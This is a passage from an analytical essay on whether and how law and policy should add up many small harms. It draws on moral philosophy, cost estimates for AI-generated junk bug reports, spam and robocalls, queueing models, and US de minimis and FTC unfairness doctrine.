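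A year later, Norcross (1998) made the argument in terms of risk in *Great harms from small benefits grow*. He starts by claiming that it is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, which would kill five of them on average. If most of the five million would take that risk to be rid of a day-long headache, it also seems better for all of them to run the risk than for all of them to have the headache. One death is therefore better than five million day-long headaches. This version bears most directly on regulation, because safety rules usually change the risks that many people run, and the victims can seldom be identified in advance. It is less persuasive when everyone knows who the victim will be.

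### Jones in the transmitter room

T. M. Scanlon's counterexample, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), involves a known victim. Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match will last another hour, and his injury will not get worse if the rescuers wait until it ends. Scanlon holds that they should free him at once, however many people are watching.

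Scanlon's reason comes from a general theory of right and wrong. Suikkanen's *Contractualism* explains that, on this theory, an action is right when it is allowed by moral principles that no one could reasonably reject. Only individuals can object to a principle, and they cannot pool their objections. Jones can therefore object to an hour of agony, while each viewer can object only to missing fifteen minutes of football. Critics reply that the theory then has trouble explaining why a rescuer should save two people from drowning rather than one. Scanlon answers that the second of the two could complain if his presence made no difference to the decision. On this view, numbers can break a tie between equally serious claims, but many small claims cannot outweigh a serious one.

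In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) wrote that developing a specific theory out of this idea may well have been a mistake. But many people who don't believe the theory still believe that the rescuers should free Jones.

Scanlon objects to adding harms across people, but his objection does not rule out adding them within one person's life. A volunteer who spends 45 minutes on each of 300 reports loses 225 hours and has one large complaint, even though no sender took more than 45 minutes. Scanlon's objection therefore does not support a regulator who dismisses each report as trivial.

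*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve 2014) looks for a middle way. Many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, yet would save one person from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. Voorhoeve's principle, Aggregate Relevant Claims, fits both judgments. It adds up only claims that are strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. One way to test a claim is to ask whether the person who has it could permissibly put it ahead of a stranger's competing claim. In the example from *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, nobody may save their own finger rather than a stranger's life, so no number of fingers counts against a life. *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve 2015), a later paper about spending on health, links the test to sympathy.

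This principle has the awkward consequence of making some choices circular. Suppose that enough bedridden people outweigh one death, that enough broken legs outweigh those bedridden people, and that a broken leg is too minor to count against a death. An official who compares the groups two at a time will then choose to help the bedridden over the dying person, those with broken legs over the bedridden, and the dying person over those with broken legs. A defender can accept this and insist that whether a harm counts depends on who else needs help, but Norcross meant his chain of harms to make that hard to believe.

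### A grave loss or a company's cost

Suppose an official can pay either to spare a million people the loss of a minute each or to keep the volunteer's project open, but not both. The million minutes total about 16,700 hours, and closing the project would lose people 2,000 hours in all. Someone who adds harms without limit, as Norcross does, would spare the million, unless the volunteer's distress is bad enough to make up the difference of about 14,700 hours. Kagan's expected hours would give the same result. Scanlon would compare the loss of ten years' work with the loss of one minute, and save the project. Voorhoeve's test also favours the project, since nobody could decently save himself a minute if a stranger would lose ten years' work as a result. The answer is less clear if the lost minute makes some people miss their trains.

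Regulators seldom face that choice. A more typical proposal would make a platform filter incoming reports, or make a chatbot company limit bulk sending, at the expense of the senders' convenience and the company's money. Suppose the filter costs the company the equivalent of 5,000 hours of work, which it passes on to ten million customers in higher prices. Each customer loses the equivalent of less than two seconds. Nobody burdened by the filter has a claim stronger than a lost minute, so Voorhoeve's principle counts every claim, and the 16,700 hours saved outweigh the 5,000 hours of cost. Comparing individuals one at a time, as Scanlon does, also favours the filter, because a minute is worth more than two seconds. Putting money values on the time could change the totals, but there would still be no grave loss to compare. A legal rule that disregards small effects therefore needs some other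 justification here, such as the expense of hearing tiny claims.

The limits on adding up small harms also apply when a remedy falls heavily on one person. The cost of a filter might ruin a developer who works alone. A public office that screens out AI-written applications might refuse a disabled person a benefit they are legally entitled to. That applicant is in a position similar to Jones's, and Scanlon and Voorhoeve would hold that the minutes saved for everyone else in the queue cannot justify the refusal. Norcross would say it depends on how many minutes are saved. He could also point out that any screening procedure will sometimes refuse the wrong person, just as any speed limit will allow some deaths.

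American law already gives grave harms special treatment. In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, Keating notes that environmental, health and safety standards often require more precaution against physical harm than efficiency would justify. He defends these standards by arguing that serious injury denies people a normal life and prevents them from pursuing most of their aims. That reason applies to Jones, but not to a company that must buy a filter. A regulator can, without contradiction, refuse to trade lives for convenience and still add up lost minutes and weigh the total against a company's costs.

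## How to measure the total harm

An estimate of a diffuse harm usually starts with a multiplication. If $N$ victims each suffer $e$ events a year, each event takes up $t$ hours and an hour is worth $v$ dollars, the yearly loss is

$$H = N \times e \times t \times v.$$

Anyone who accepts that small losses may be added together can estimate the total harm by multiplying the number of junk reports by the cost of checking each one. Suppose 2,000 free software projects each receive 14 junk reports a month, each report takes 45 minutes to check, and an hour of work is worth $40. All four figures are invented, and the load is much heavier than in the example at the start. Each report costs $30 in time. In a year, the projects receive 336,000 reports and spend 252,000 hours checking them, a loss of about $10.1 million. A single project loses 126 hours, or $5,040.

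Researchers have applied the same multiplication to junk email in universities, according to Times Higher Education's *Dealing with spam emails ‘costs academia more than peer review’*. They assumed that an academic receives four or five targeted spam emails a day, spends five seconds on each and earns $50 an hour. That comes to a little over two hours a year per academic, worth more than $100, which they multiplied by the number of researchers worldwide.

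The averages in such a sum need care, because junk is seldom spread evenly. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular software projects for pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that maintainers had labelled as AI slop. It found 1,786 by the end of July 2026, all in 76 projects. The mean was 23.5 per affected project, but the median was 4.5, and two projects received 42% of the total. Multiplying the mean by all 10,000 projects would give 235,000, more than 130 times the number found. The 1,786 is a minimum, since the search found only pull requests that somebody had marked with words such as "slop".

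The time per event is harder to find. The median pull request in this collection changed 37 lines and drew one comment, so many probably took far less than 45 minutes to handle, but neither figure measures the maintainer's time.

### What an unpaid hour is worth

A volunteer earns nothing for checking reports, so the $40 has to be estimated another way. Economists can use the opportunity cost, which is the value of what the volunteer would otherwise have done and is often estimated from wages. They can also use the replacement cost, the price of hiring someone to do the work. The total in the example would be $3.8 million if the volunteers were students who could earn $15 an hour, and $25.2 million if they were security consultants who charge $100. Both methods leave out how unpleasant the work is. Someone who gives up evenings to write software and spends them reading false reports may lose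 more than either method counts.

Governments have argued for decades about how to value unpaid time in transport planning, because the main benefit of many roads is that people arrive a little sooner. The US Department of Transportation's guidance values an hour of local personal travel at half of the median household's hourly income, and uses the same rate per minute for small and large time savings. Other countries, including Germany, have at times used a lower rate for small savings. Supporters of the lower rate point out that people can rarely do anything with one extra minute, and that survey respondents often value small savings less per minute than large ones.

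Those who favour the full rate reply that a discount makes the value of a road depend on how planners divide it up. Suppose a government builds a bypass in ten stages, each saving drivers one minute. An analyst who ignores single minutes would value every stage at nothing, although drivers save ten minutes in total. Some people also have no slack, like those who missed the hourly train in the earlier example, and an average value per minute already includes their losses.

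This dispute hardly affects the bug reports, since 45 minutes is long enough to do something useful, but it matters a great deal for junk email, where the whole estimate is a sum of losses that each last only seconds.

### Why delay grows faster than the number of reports

The sum charges every junk report the same $30. Delay does not work like that. Suppose the volunteers on each project can check 40 reports a month, which takes them 30 hours, and 25 genuine reports arrive. The simplest formula for a queue gives the average time from a report's arrival until somebody has finished checking it:

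$$\text{waiting time} = \frac{1}{\text{capacity} - \text{arrivals}}.$$

With capacity and arrivals per month, the answer is in months. The table converts it to days, at 30 days to the month.

| Junk reports a month | Hours spent checking junk | Average wait for a genuine report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 days |
| 10 | 7.5 | 6 days |
| 13 | 9.75 | 15 days |
| 14 | 10.5 | 30 days |
| 15 or more | 11.25 or more | no limit |

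Waits grow even before the volunteers reach capacity because reports arrive irregularly. Volunteers can't save unused time from a quiet week for a busy one, and the less spare time they have, the longer they take to clear the backlog from a busy week. Going from no junk reports to one a month adds about three and a half hours to each wait, while going from 13 to 14 a month adds 15 days, about a hundred times as much.

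When a project gets 14 junk reports a month, its 25 genuine reports that month each wait 28 days longer. Across 2,000 projects, that adds up to 16.8 million days of extra waiting a year. If each day of delay to a genuine report cost its sender and the software's users just 60 cents between them, the delay would cost as much as all the checking.

Bichler and Gopal use this formula in their model of journals, but they describe the queue as a convenient device, not a literal account of how editors work. The formula gives a long-run average, and a project that went from no junk to 14 junk reports a month would need more than ten years to settle at 30 days. "No limit" means that the backlog keeps growing, as it did for the volunteer described earlier, who could check four reports a week and received five. Real maintainers would act before it grew very long, for example by closing the queue or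 reading the most promising reports first.

The same arithmetic applies when a public office receives longer letters. If each genuine report in the example took an hour to check, the 30 hours would cover only 30 reports, and the average wait would be six days even with no junk reports. Schmitz and colleagues point out that many government services run close to capacity because of tight budgets or legal duties to keep overheads low. A little extra work delays such services the most.

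Giving the volunteers AI tools may not help. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team that can hand tasks to an AI system, and finds cases in which people spend less time per task on average but tasks wait longer. Waiting time depends on how much handling times vary as well as on their average, so a tool that makes most checks quick but a few very slow can lengthen waits even if it lowers the average. An overloaded team gains only if reviewing the AI's work and fixing the errors that slip through takes less time than doing the task by hand. Suppose a maintainer can review an AI-written assessment of a report in 20 minutes, but one assessment in five is wrong and causes three hours of extra work. Each report then takes 56 minutes on average, compared with 45 without the tool.

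The harm is worse when the load is uneven. If half the projects received 28 junk reports a month and the others none, the sum would still be $10.1 million. The projects without junk reports would answer genuine ones in two days, while the backlog at the others would grow by 13 reports a month. The sum would also overstate the hours spent, since volunteers at the overloaded projects would not have time to check everything. *Flow-by-Flow*, a 2026 proposal for handling large volumes of submissions, concludes that delay stays bounded only if the institution controls how much it admits.

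### Losses that hours do not record

*Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law* (McKenna and Hartzog, 2026) distinguishes two ways in which the amount of an activity matters. When "scale is more", the total harm depends on the number of instances, but the kind of harm stays the same. When "scale is different", new kinds of effect appear once the activity passes some amount. The paper's clearest example is herd immunity, which protects even unvaccinated people once enough others are vaccinated. Vaccinating 80% of the required number of people does not produce 80% of herd immunity.

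Lawmakers who think only in terms of "more" may overlook a harm because each instance looks trivial and they picture the total as a multiple of something trivial. Some American statutes multiply penalties in this way. The legal scholar Paul Ohm, cited by McKenna and Hartzog, gives the example of $10,000 for each victim of an illegal wiretap.

A steep curve is not enough to make scale "different", since McKenna and Hartzog allow that harm of the first kind need not rise in proportion. But they count a change in who is affected as one of the ways in which scale can be different, and the queue seems to qualify on that ground. Volunteers do the checking, while the delay affects people who sent genuine reports and users who wait for a fix. The line is blurred here, because those people already waited two days when there was no junk.

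A project that closes is a clearer case. Suppose one in a hundred of the 2,000 projects closes in a year because its volunteers have had enough, and each closure takes 2,000 hours of volunteers' and users' time, as in the earlier example. That adds 40,000 hours, worth $1.6 million. If one in twenty closes, it adds $8 million, almost as much as the time spent checking. Nobody has counted how many projects close for this reason, so the true figure could fall within or outside this range.

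AI can also drive volunteers away without sending them anything. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when AI agents assemble software from free components and their users stop reading the documentation or reporting bugs. Many maintainers are rewarded through that contact. If it is their only source of income, then in the model fewer people share software, its quality falls and users end up worse off, even though programmers are more productive. A count of junk reports would not include this loss.

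Worthless submissions can reduce the value of acceptance at a journal. Suppose a journal receives 25 genuine papers and 14 worthless ones, and reviewers accept the worthless ones half as often as the genuine ones. About 78% of accepted papers are then genuine. In Bichler and Gopal's model, readers give such an acceptance less credit, so authors have less reason to submit good work, and the genuine share falls further. Past a certain volume of worthless papers, the journal can suddenly lose all its genuine authors, even if reviewers spend no more hours than before.

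*AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) treats low-quality generated code as a tragedy of the commons, in which people acting sensibly as individuals use up a shared resource. That resource includes reviewers' time, but the developers the paper draws on also worried about trust between contributors and the training of new programmers. These losses have no obvious unit, which is a reason to describe them alongside the total instead of inventing a price for them.

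Economists have also tried to put congestion and benefits into one model. In Zhang and Zhang (2026), *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, every consumer bears a cost of

$$\beta \ln(1 + \eta D),$$

where $D$ is the volume of AI-generated content on the market, $\beta$ is how much the clutter bothers people and $\eta$ is a scaling factor. In the baseline simulation, total welfare rises by 261%, largely because cheap content reaches consumers who previously bought nothing. When $\beta$ is high, welfare first rises with the volume of AI content and then falls. These results come from a simulated market with 1,000 consumers, so they show how the forces could combine and not how large they are.

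In the logarithmic model, each further item adds less harm than the one before. With $\beta$ and $\eta$ both equal to one, the first ten units of content cause a harm of 2.4 and the next ten add only about 0.65. In the queue model, each further report adds more harm than the one before. The logarithm probably suits a reader who browses a crowded website and can ignore most of it, and the queue suits an office that must answer every letter. An analyst who applied the logarithm to a benefits office would wrongly conclude that each extra submission does less damage as the number of submissions grows.

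### Spam, robocalls and the externality ratio

Email spam has the longest record of such estimates. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year. They also estimated, using data from computer scientists who had infiltrated spammers' operations, that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide. Dividing the cost to others by the revenue gives what they call the externality ratio, here about 100 to 1. A ratio this high means that stopping the activity would cost the people who profit from it very little compared with what it would save everyone else. The true ratio may be higher, because the cost estimate covers only the United States and the revenue estimate covers the whole world.

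The inputs are uncertain. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), a post by an economist who had discussed the paper at a conference, gives the spammers' benefit as about $300 million, which would lower the ratio to about 67. It also says that 900,000 spam messages a day get past the filters. If those messages accounted for the whole $20 billion, each would cost about $61. The writer almost certainly meant 900 million, at about six cents each. It is easy to be off by a factor of a thousand when multiplying several large and small numbers.

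Other estimates from the time were much higher. Rao and Reiley contrast their figure with the often-cited $50 billion, and Virus Bulletin's *Spam costing US companies over $70 billion per year* (2007) reported a survey that arrived at $71 billion. Workers in that survey received 21 spam messages a day and spent 16 seconds on each, between five and six minutes in total, or 1.2% of their working time. Stop Junk Mail (2012), a British campaign blog, objected to Rao and Reiley's study that the seconds people spend on spam would not otherwise have been productive. This is the same argument as the transport planners', and it is stronger against counting the time as an employer's lost output than against counting it as time people would rather not spend on spam.

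In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission put the cost of scam calls at $13.5 billion, according to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. Only $3 billion of that, about $9 for each American, was nuisance and wasted time. The other $10.5 billion was money that scammers took, and such losses are often large for the victim. According to NCLC (2022), a report by the National Consumer Law Center, almost 60 million people lost over $29 billion in a year, or nearly $500 each. A total that includes both kinds of harm therefore combines small harms spread over many people with larger losses concentrated on fewer.

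The National Consumer Law Center reports that 70% of Americans no longer answer calls from numbers they do not recognise. As a result, health care providers and businesses spend more to reach people, and patients miss urgent calls. This harm depends on scale, since one scam call a year would hardly change how people use a telephone. EPIC notes that the official estimate left out the loss of trust in the phone system.

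*Taking on the Annoyance Economy*, a 2026 report by the progressive think tank Groundwork Collaborative, gives the largest recent total. It estimates that wasted time, fees and other hassles cost American families at least $165 billion a year. Groundwork's researchers took the time people spend on frustrating tasks from existing studies and converted it into dollars (Fortune, 2026). Spam and robocalls account for over $32 billion, according to *ICYMI*, a Groundwork press summary. The gap between this figure and Rao and Reiley's $20 billion doesn't show that spam has grown, because theirs covered only email. The $165 billion also includes $90 billion in junk fees, which move money from customers to companies, whereas time spent on hold benefits hardly anyone.

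### A harm with a meter: electricity bills

Data centres' effect on electricity bills is also small for each household and large in total, but it is much easier to measure. PJM, which runs the power grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States, holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in future years. Utilities pass the cost on to their customers. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, has recalculated the auction results without data centres' demand and compared them with the actual ones. For the three auctions held between July 2024 and December 2025, it attributed $23.1 billion of the $47.2 billion total, or 49%, to data centres.

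Those auctions cover three years of supply. If the cost attributed to data centres were divided equally among everyone in the region, each person would pay about $115 a year, or less than $10 a month, though businesses pay part of it directly. No household could work out this share from its own bill, and few would sue over it.

The estimate is possible because the grid operator records every bid and the auction follows fixed rules, so an analyst can run it again with one input changed. Nobody can do the same for curl to see what its year would have been like without chatbots. The $23.1 billion still depends on assumptions. It includes demand from data centres that companies have forecast but not yet built, and it holds the supply of power plants fixed, although owners might have closed more plants if demand had been lower. Most of the money also goes to the owners of power plants, so customers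 lose it but the owners gain it, as with junk fees. The 252,000 hours in the bug-report example have a lower estimated value, but nobody gains the lost time.

### Errors in both directions

The total for the bug reports includes junk that would have arrived without AI. Suppose four of the 14 monthly junk reports come from people who would have sent them anyway. AI's share of the checking cost is then ten fourteenths, or about $7.2 million. The delay cannot be divided this way. If only the ten AI reports were removed, a genuine report would wait 2.7 days instead of 30, about 27 days less. If only the other four were removed, it would wait six days, 24 days less. If one agency took credit for stopping the AI reports and another for stopping the rest, together they would claim 51 days, although junk added only 28.

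The AI share is usually unknown. Senders disclosed using AI in only 14% of the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues collected, and some maintainers gave no reason for their label beyond the code looking like AI to them. The AI share of the surges in public services is also usually unknown, so an honest estimate would give the total increase in work and, separately, how much of it might have other causes.

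Double counting can also inflate the total. The value of a volunteer's hour already includes what the volunteer would have done with it, so an analyst who also adds the value of an unwritten feature counts the same loss twice. A project that closes in January loses its users, but it also stops spending 126 hours a year on junk, so the analyst should subtract those hours from the total. The total should include the money a company spends on filters, but not the hours the filters save.

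A total of costs also leaves out what the senders gain. In the bug-report example, if one junk report in a thousand wrongly earned a $500 reward, the senders would gain $168,000 a year while imposing $10.1 million in checking costs, about 60 times as much. In public services, the gain can be larger than the harm. Schmitz and colleagues list the burdens that AI can take off applicants, such as working out whether they are eligible, writing in legal language and chasing a reply. If a chatbot saves an applicant three hours and adds an hour to an official's work, the total time spent falls by two hours, although the official's queue gets longer.

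People also adapt. In the survey that Virus Bulletin reported, the time workers spent on each spam message fell from 30 seconds to 16 in about three years, while filters cut the number of messages that reached them from 29 a day to 21. The estimated cost per worker fell from $1,934 a year to $713. If maintainers' time per junk report fell by the same proportion, each report would take 24 minutes and the total in the example would fall to $5.4 million. At the student's rate of $15 an hour, it would be only $2 million, compared with $25.2 million at the consultant's rate with no adaptation. This twelvefold range doesn't include the harm from delay or closures.

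McKenna and Hartzog observe that a harmful activity can become less harmful as it becomes normal. Quiet electric cars endanger pedestrians who listen for engines, but people would stop relying on their ears if every car were electric. Rao and Reiley, by contrast, point out that spam would cost much more if firms had not paid for protection against it. A low count of lost hours may therefore mean that the harm was small or that people gave something up to avoid it. Someone who stops answering unknown numbers loses almost no time to robocalls but may miss a call from the hospital.

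## De minimis rules: when law ignores a small harm

The junk bug reports in the last example cost volunteers $10.1 million a year, but a judge who looks at a single report sees a loss of $30. A de minimis rule lets a court or regulator disregard an effect because it is too small. The name comes from the legal maxim *de minimis non curat lex*, "the law does not concern itself with trifles". Legislators sometimes write the exception into a statute. In 1981 the US Congress let steel companies postpone some clean-air deadlines if any breaches of their existing obligations were "de minimis in nature". The Department of Justice's legal opinion *Steel Industry Compliance Extension Act of 1981* (1981) took the phrase in its ordinary sense of negligible or inconsequential. When a statute has no such exception, judges and officials have to decide whether to read one in.

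People give two reasons for the law to ignore a small harm. One is that a small matter can take up more of a court's time than it is worth. The other is that enforcing a rule against a breach that changes almost nothing achieves almost nothing, even when enforcement takes little effort.

Both reasons appear in disputes about unpaid minutes at work. In 1946 the US Supreme Court held that employers could disregard a few seconds or minutes beyond scheduled hours. In 2018 the California Supreme Court refused to apply that rule to a Starbucks supervisor who spent four to ten minutes a day closing the shop after clocking out. The unpaid time came to 12 hours and 50 minutes over 17 months, worth $102.67 at the minimum wage, and the judges thought that sum mattered to someone paid by the hour. They also noted that technology had made small amounts of time easier to record, so the cost of enforcement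 had fallen.

### What a threshold measures

The same harm is trivial when counted as four minutes a day but not when counted as $102.67. The difference comes from the unit of account, which is the unit over which a rule adds up harm before comparing the total with a threshold. It can be one act, one victim, one incident, one company or the whole population. The table applies two hypothetical thresholds to the bug reports, assuming that people wrote 40% of them with one company's chatbot.

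| Unit of account | Loss | Above $1,000? | Above $5 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report | $30 | No | No |
| One project, over a year | $5,040 | Yes | No |
| One chatbot company, over a year | $4.0 million | Yes | No |
| All 2,000 projects, over a year | $10.1 million | Yes | Yes |

A $1,000 threshold excludes every report if it applies per report, but includes them all if it applies per project. A per-victim threshold can also exclude a large harm if it is spread over enough victims. If the same 336,000 reports went to 20,000 projects, each project would lose $504 and fall below the threshold, though the total loss would be the same. Parfit's Harmless Torturers similarly spread the pain they cause over many victims, so that no one torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

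Measuring harm over the whole population has the opposite fault, because almost anything popular then exceeds the threshold. A website that loads a tenth of a second too slowly wastes about 28,000 hours of its users' time over a billion visits, yet few people would want a regulator to intervene. A rule that measures harm this way therefore needs another test, such as weighing the harm against the activity's benefits.

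Often nobody chooses the unit deliberately. McKenna and Hartzog give the example of "dark patterns", website designs that manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make. The harm to any one user can seem de minimis, but its nature becomes clearer at scale.

### Exempting small polluters

American judges worked out much of the modern doctrine in disputes about pollution. In 1977 Congress required companies to get a permit before building a major new source of pollution in an area with clean air. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then exempted sources that would emit less than 50 tons a year from part of the permit review. Industry and environmental groups challenged its regulations in *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many cases against agencies. The court found no basis in the statute for the exemption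 as EPA had defended it, but accepted that agencies have some power to overlook trifles. Unless Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid", an agency can usually exempt cases where regulation would bring "a gain of trivial or no value", but it must prove that the gain is that small.

The de minimis power covers only trivial harms and does not let an agency weigh costs against benefits. Suppose reviewing one source costs $20,000. The agency may skip the review if it would prevent $5 worth of damage, but it may not call $12,000 worth trivial, even though the review would still cost more than it saves. To exempt that source, the agency would have to show that the particular statute allows it to trade benefits for costs. This protects the victims of diffuse harm to some extent, since an official cannot dismiss a real loss as trivial just because it is expensive to prevent.

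But the gain from reviewing one small source may be trivial even when the gain from reviewing a thousand is not. The judges quoted Senator Gary Hart, who had said that sulphur dioxide has the same effects whether it comes from one large source or 1,000 small ones. Congress dealt with this by requiring permits only from major facilities while also limiting how much pollution could rise in each area. Emissions from small sources count towards that limit, and if the total exceeds it, the state has to correct the violation. A similar rule for generated text would leave individual senders alone and require a platform to act once their combined submissions exceeded what the recipients could check.

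EPA also argued that it could not handle the number of cases. In response, the judges cited an earlier water pollution dispute in which EPA had wanted to exempt runoff to avoid processing millions of permit applications. The court had rejected that exemption because the agency could issue general permits, each covering many sources on the same terms. How much work enforcement takes depends partly on whether officials handle small cases one at a time.

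### Two dyes with tiny cancer risks

In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit dealt with a statute in which Congress had been extraordinarily rigid. The Delaney Clause of 1960 prohibited any colour additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had nevertheless approved two dyes that caused cancer in laboratory animals, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for cosmetics applied to the outside of the body. A panel of government scientists estimated a user's lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. The FDA claimed authority to ignore such small risks and set a general threshold of one in a million.

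The judges agreed that the risks were trivial. They noted that eating one peanut with the permitted level of aflatoxins, which are poisons produced by mould, every 250 days carries a lifetime risk of one in a million. But they ruled, "with some reluctance", that the FDA could not approve the dyes. Congress had given the agency discretion over every danger from colour additives except cancer. Scientists had asked a House committee for a power to permit minute amounts of carcinogens, and the committee had refused. Legislators were alarmed about cancer, thought dyes had little value and expected the agency to come back to them if the science changed.

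The FDA could not justify an exemption by the cost of enforcement either, because it had already paid for the animal tests and risk assessments. A cut-off saves work only when an official can easily tell that a case falls below it. Volunteers who check bug reports have the same problem, because permission to ignore worthless reports saves them no time if it takes 45 minutes to find out which ones are worthless.

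A ban on trivial risks can also do harm. The judges pointed out that a manufacturer barred from using a dye with a one-in-20-million cancer risk might switch to a non-carcinogenic dye with a one-in-10-million risk from other toxic effects. Nobody seems to have warned Congress about this possibility.

The judges' comparisons with peanuts and smoking were all per person, and the difference between the two dyes is clearer when the harm is counted across the population. If all 240 million Americans of the time had run the worst-case risk, the red dye would have caused about 27 cancers over their lifetimes, while the orange dye would have had about a one in 80 chance of causing even one. A risk at the FDA's general threshold would have caused 240. The real numbers would have been much lower, because the panel made cautious assumptions and far fewer people used the dyes. Still, only the orange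 dye's risk is trivial both per person and across the population.

### Adler's case against cut-offs

Matthew Adler, a legal scholar, thinks de minimis cut-offs have no justification in principle. His *Why De Minimis?* (2007) shows how common they are and how much they vary. The FDA uses one in a million for some food additives, while the Occupational Safety and Health Administration does not regulate a workplace carcinogen if a worker's lifetime risk is well below one in a thousand. These cut-offs apply to the probability of a grave harm. The volunteers' harm is certain and small, but much of Adler's argument applies to it too.

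He starts with an ideal official who wants the best expected result and can do any calculation at no cost. If a policy $A$ leads to some harm with probability $p$, the official values the policy at

$$V(A) = p \times V_{\text{harm}} + (1-p) \times V_{\text{no harm}}.$$

As $p$ gets smaller, the harm counts for less, but it never stops counting. Under a cut-off, an official treats $p$ as zero below some line, which will sometimes lead to a worse choice. The same is true of a cut-off on the size of a loss, because a minute is worth less than an hour but is still worth something.

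Another problem with a cut-off on each person's risk is that it ignores how many people are exposed. Suppose a factory exposes 1,000 neighbours to a one-in-100,000 risk of death, and a food additive exposes 300 million people to a risk of one in two million. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 from the factory and 150 from the additive. With a cut-off of one in a million, the law would cover the factory's risk but ignore the additive's. Adler argues in an earlier article, *Against 'Individual Risk'*, that regulators should instead use a measure that reflects the size of the exposed population.

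Someone who believes in individual rights might defend cut-offs by arguing that a tiny risk wrongs nobody. Adler replies that a person who plays Russian roulette with a stranger, using a bomb with a one-in-10-million chance of exploding, does wrong the stranger if it goes off. He thinks the test should be whether the benefits justify the risk. He describes a factory that saves $70 million a year by using a dirtier process that is expected to kill ten people a year. At $6 million a life, the deaths cost $60 million. A believer in rights would forbid the process, because saving money does not justify killing people unless the benefit is many times the harm. If the risk fell a hundredfold and the savings stayed the same, the benefit would be $70 million and the harm $0.6 million, so the process might be acceptable. If the savings then also fell a hundredfold, to $0.7 million, the process would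 be wrong again, although no neighbour's risk would exceed one in a million. A cut-off at one in a million would permit the process in both cases.

### Cost and manageability

Adler takes seriously the defence that cut-offs save officials' limited time. Using a cut-off as a screen saves effort if testing a case against it and then doing a short analysis takes less work than a full analysis. Some cut-offs must be justified in this way, but Adler argues that nobody has a good method for telling which. A cut-off at a probability of one in ten would save a great deal of work but let terrible risks through. To find out whether a shortcut is worth using, an official would have to work out what the full analysis would have recommended, which is the work the shortcut was meant to avoid. The official also can't safely ignore many unlikely outcomes one by one, because their combined probability may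 be large.

In a footnote, Adler applies the same reasoning to American injury law, which does not compensate trivial harms. The reason to compensate someone for such a harm is weak, and the cost of a lawsuit may outweigh it. If hearing one claim for a $30 loss costs $2,000, hearing all 336,000 claims separately would cost $672 million to recover $10.1 million. If one proceeding could handle them all for $1 million, cost would no longer be a reason to refuse. Cost therefore justifies declining tiny claims one at a time, but it does not justify ignoring their total. Whether a court can hear them together depends on the rules for collective claims and on standing, the requirement in US federal courts that each claimant show a concrete injury.

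Cut-offs might also keep officials honest, since a court can check a number more easily than a judgment about costs and benefits. Adler doubts this, because experts regularly dispute how an agency has calculated a risk, and such disputes are much harder to settle than whether a car exceeded 55 miles an hour. His objection is weaker for generated submissions if the cut-off is a simple count, because a platform can tell more easily whether an account has sent more than twenty reports in a day than whether those reports have cost their recipients more than $1,000.

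Philosophers still disagree about whether a rational person may ignore tiny risks. *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (Smith 2022) defends the practice by measuring risk without probabilities, roughly by how abnormal the circumstances would have to be for the harm to occur. Lundgren and Stefánsson raised three objections, and Smith responded to them in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. Even if Smith is right, his defence would not excuse a regulator who ignored junk reports, because a volunteer losing 45 minutes to one is not abnormal.

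### Small harms to many consumers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law in the United States, considers harm to consumers as a group when deciding whether a business practice is "unfair" and may be prohibited. In a letter to two senators who wanted to know how it interpreted "unfair", the FTC (1980) said it looked mainly for consumer injury and was not concerned with "trivial or merely speculative harms". A footnote adds that an injury may be substantial if it "does a small harm to a large number of people".

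Congress wrote the test into statute in 1994, as section 45(n) of title 15 of the US Code. The FTC may declare a practice unfair only if it meets three conditions:

1. The practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

In 1980, the pest control company Orkin raised the fees on about 207,000 contracts that had promised customers lifetime protection against termites at a fixed annual rate. The increase brought in more than $7 million over four years, an average of about $34 per contract, or $8.50 a year. Few customers would have sued over that amount. The FTC found the practice unfair, and in 1988 a federal appeals court upheld the decision, agreeing that the injury was substantial in total even though it might be small for each customer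 in any one year.

FTC commissioners have since disagreed about whether to count the victims or calculate their share of all customers. In 2014 the FTC accused Apple of failing to tell parents that entering a password could let a child keep buying things inside an app for 15 minutes. Apple had received at least tens of thousands of complaints and agreed to refund at least $32.5 million. Commissioner Joshua Wright dissented, partly because the affected parents were a minuscule percentage of Apple's customers. A percentage is a poor measure of diffuse harm because a company with more customers can injure more people without the percentage rising. The majority counted the injured people and weighed their losses against the benefits of the disputed practice alone, not those of Apple's products as a whole.

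That choice would matter in a case about AI-generated submissions. A chatbot's benefits are enormous if one counts everything people do with it, but the benefit of letting a single account send hundreds of unchecked reports is much smaller. The volunteers' total loss of $10.1 million would probably be substantial under the 1980 footnote. They could avoid it by closing their reporting channels, but they would then lose the genuine reports too, so they arguably cannot *reasonably* avoid the injury. The FTC made a similar point in its letter about consumers, who could in theory hire experts to test every product or sue every bad seller but cannot afford to. It is less clear that a volunteer who maintains free software is a "consumer".

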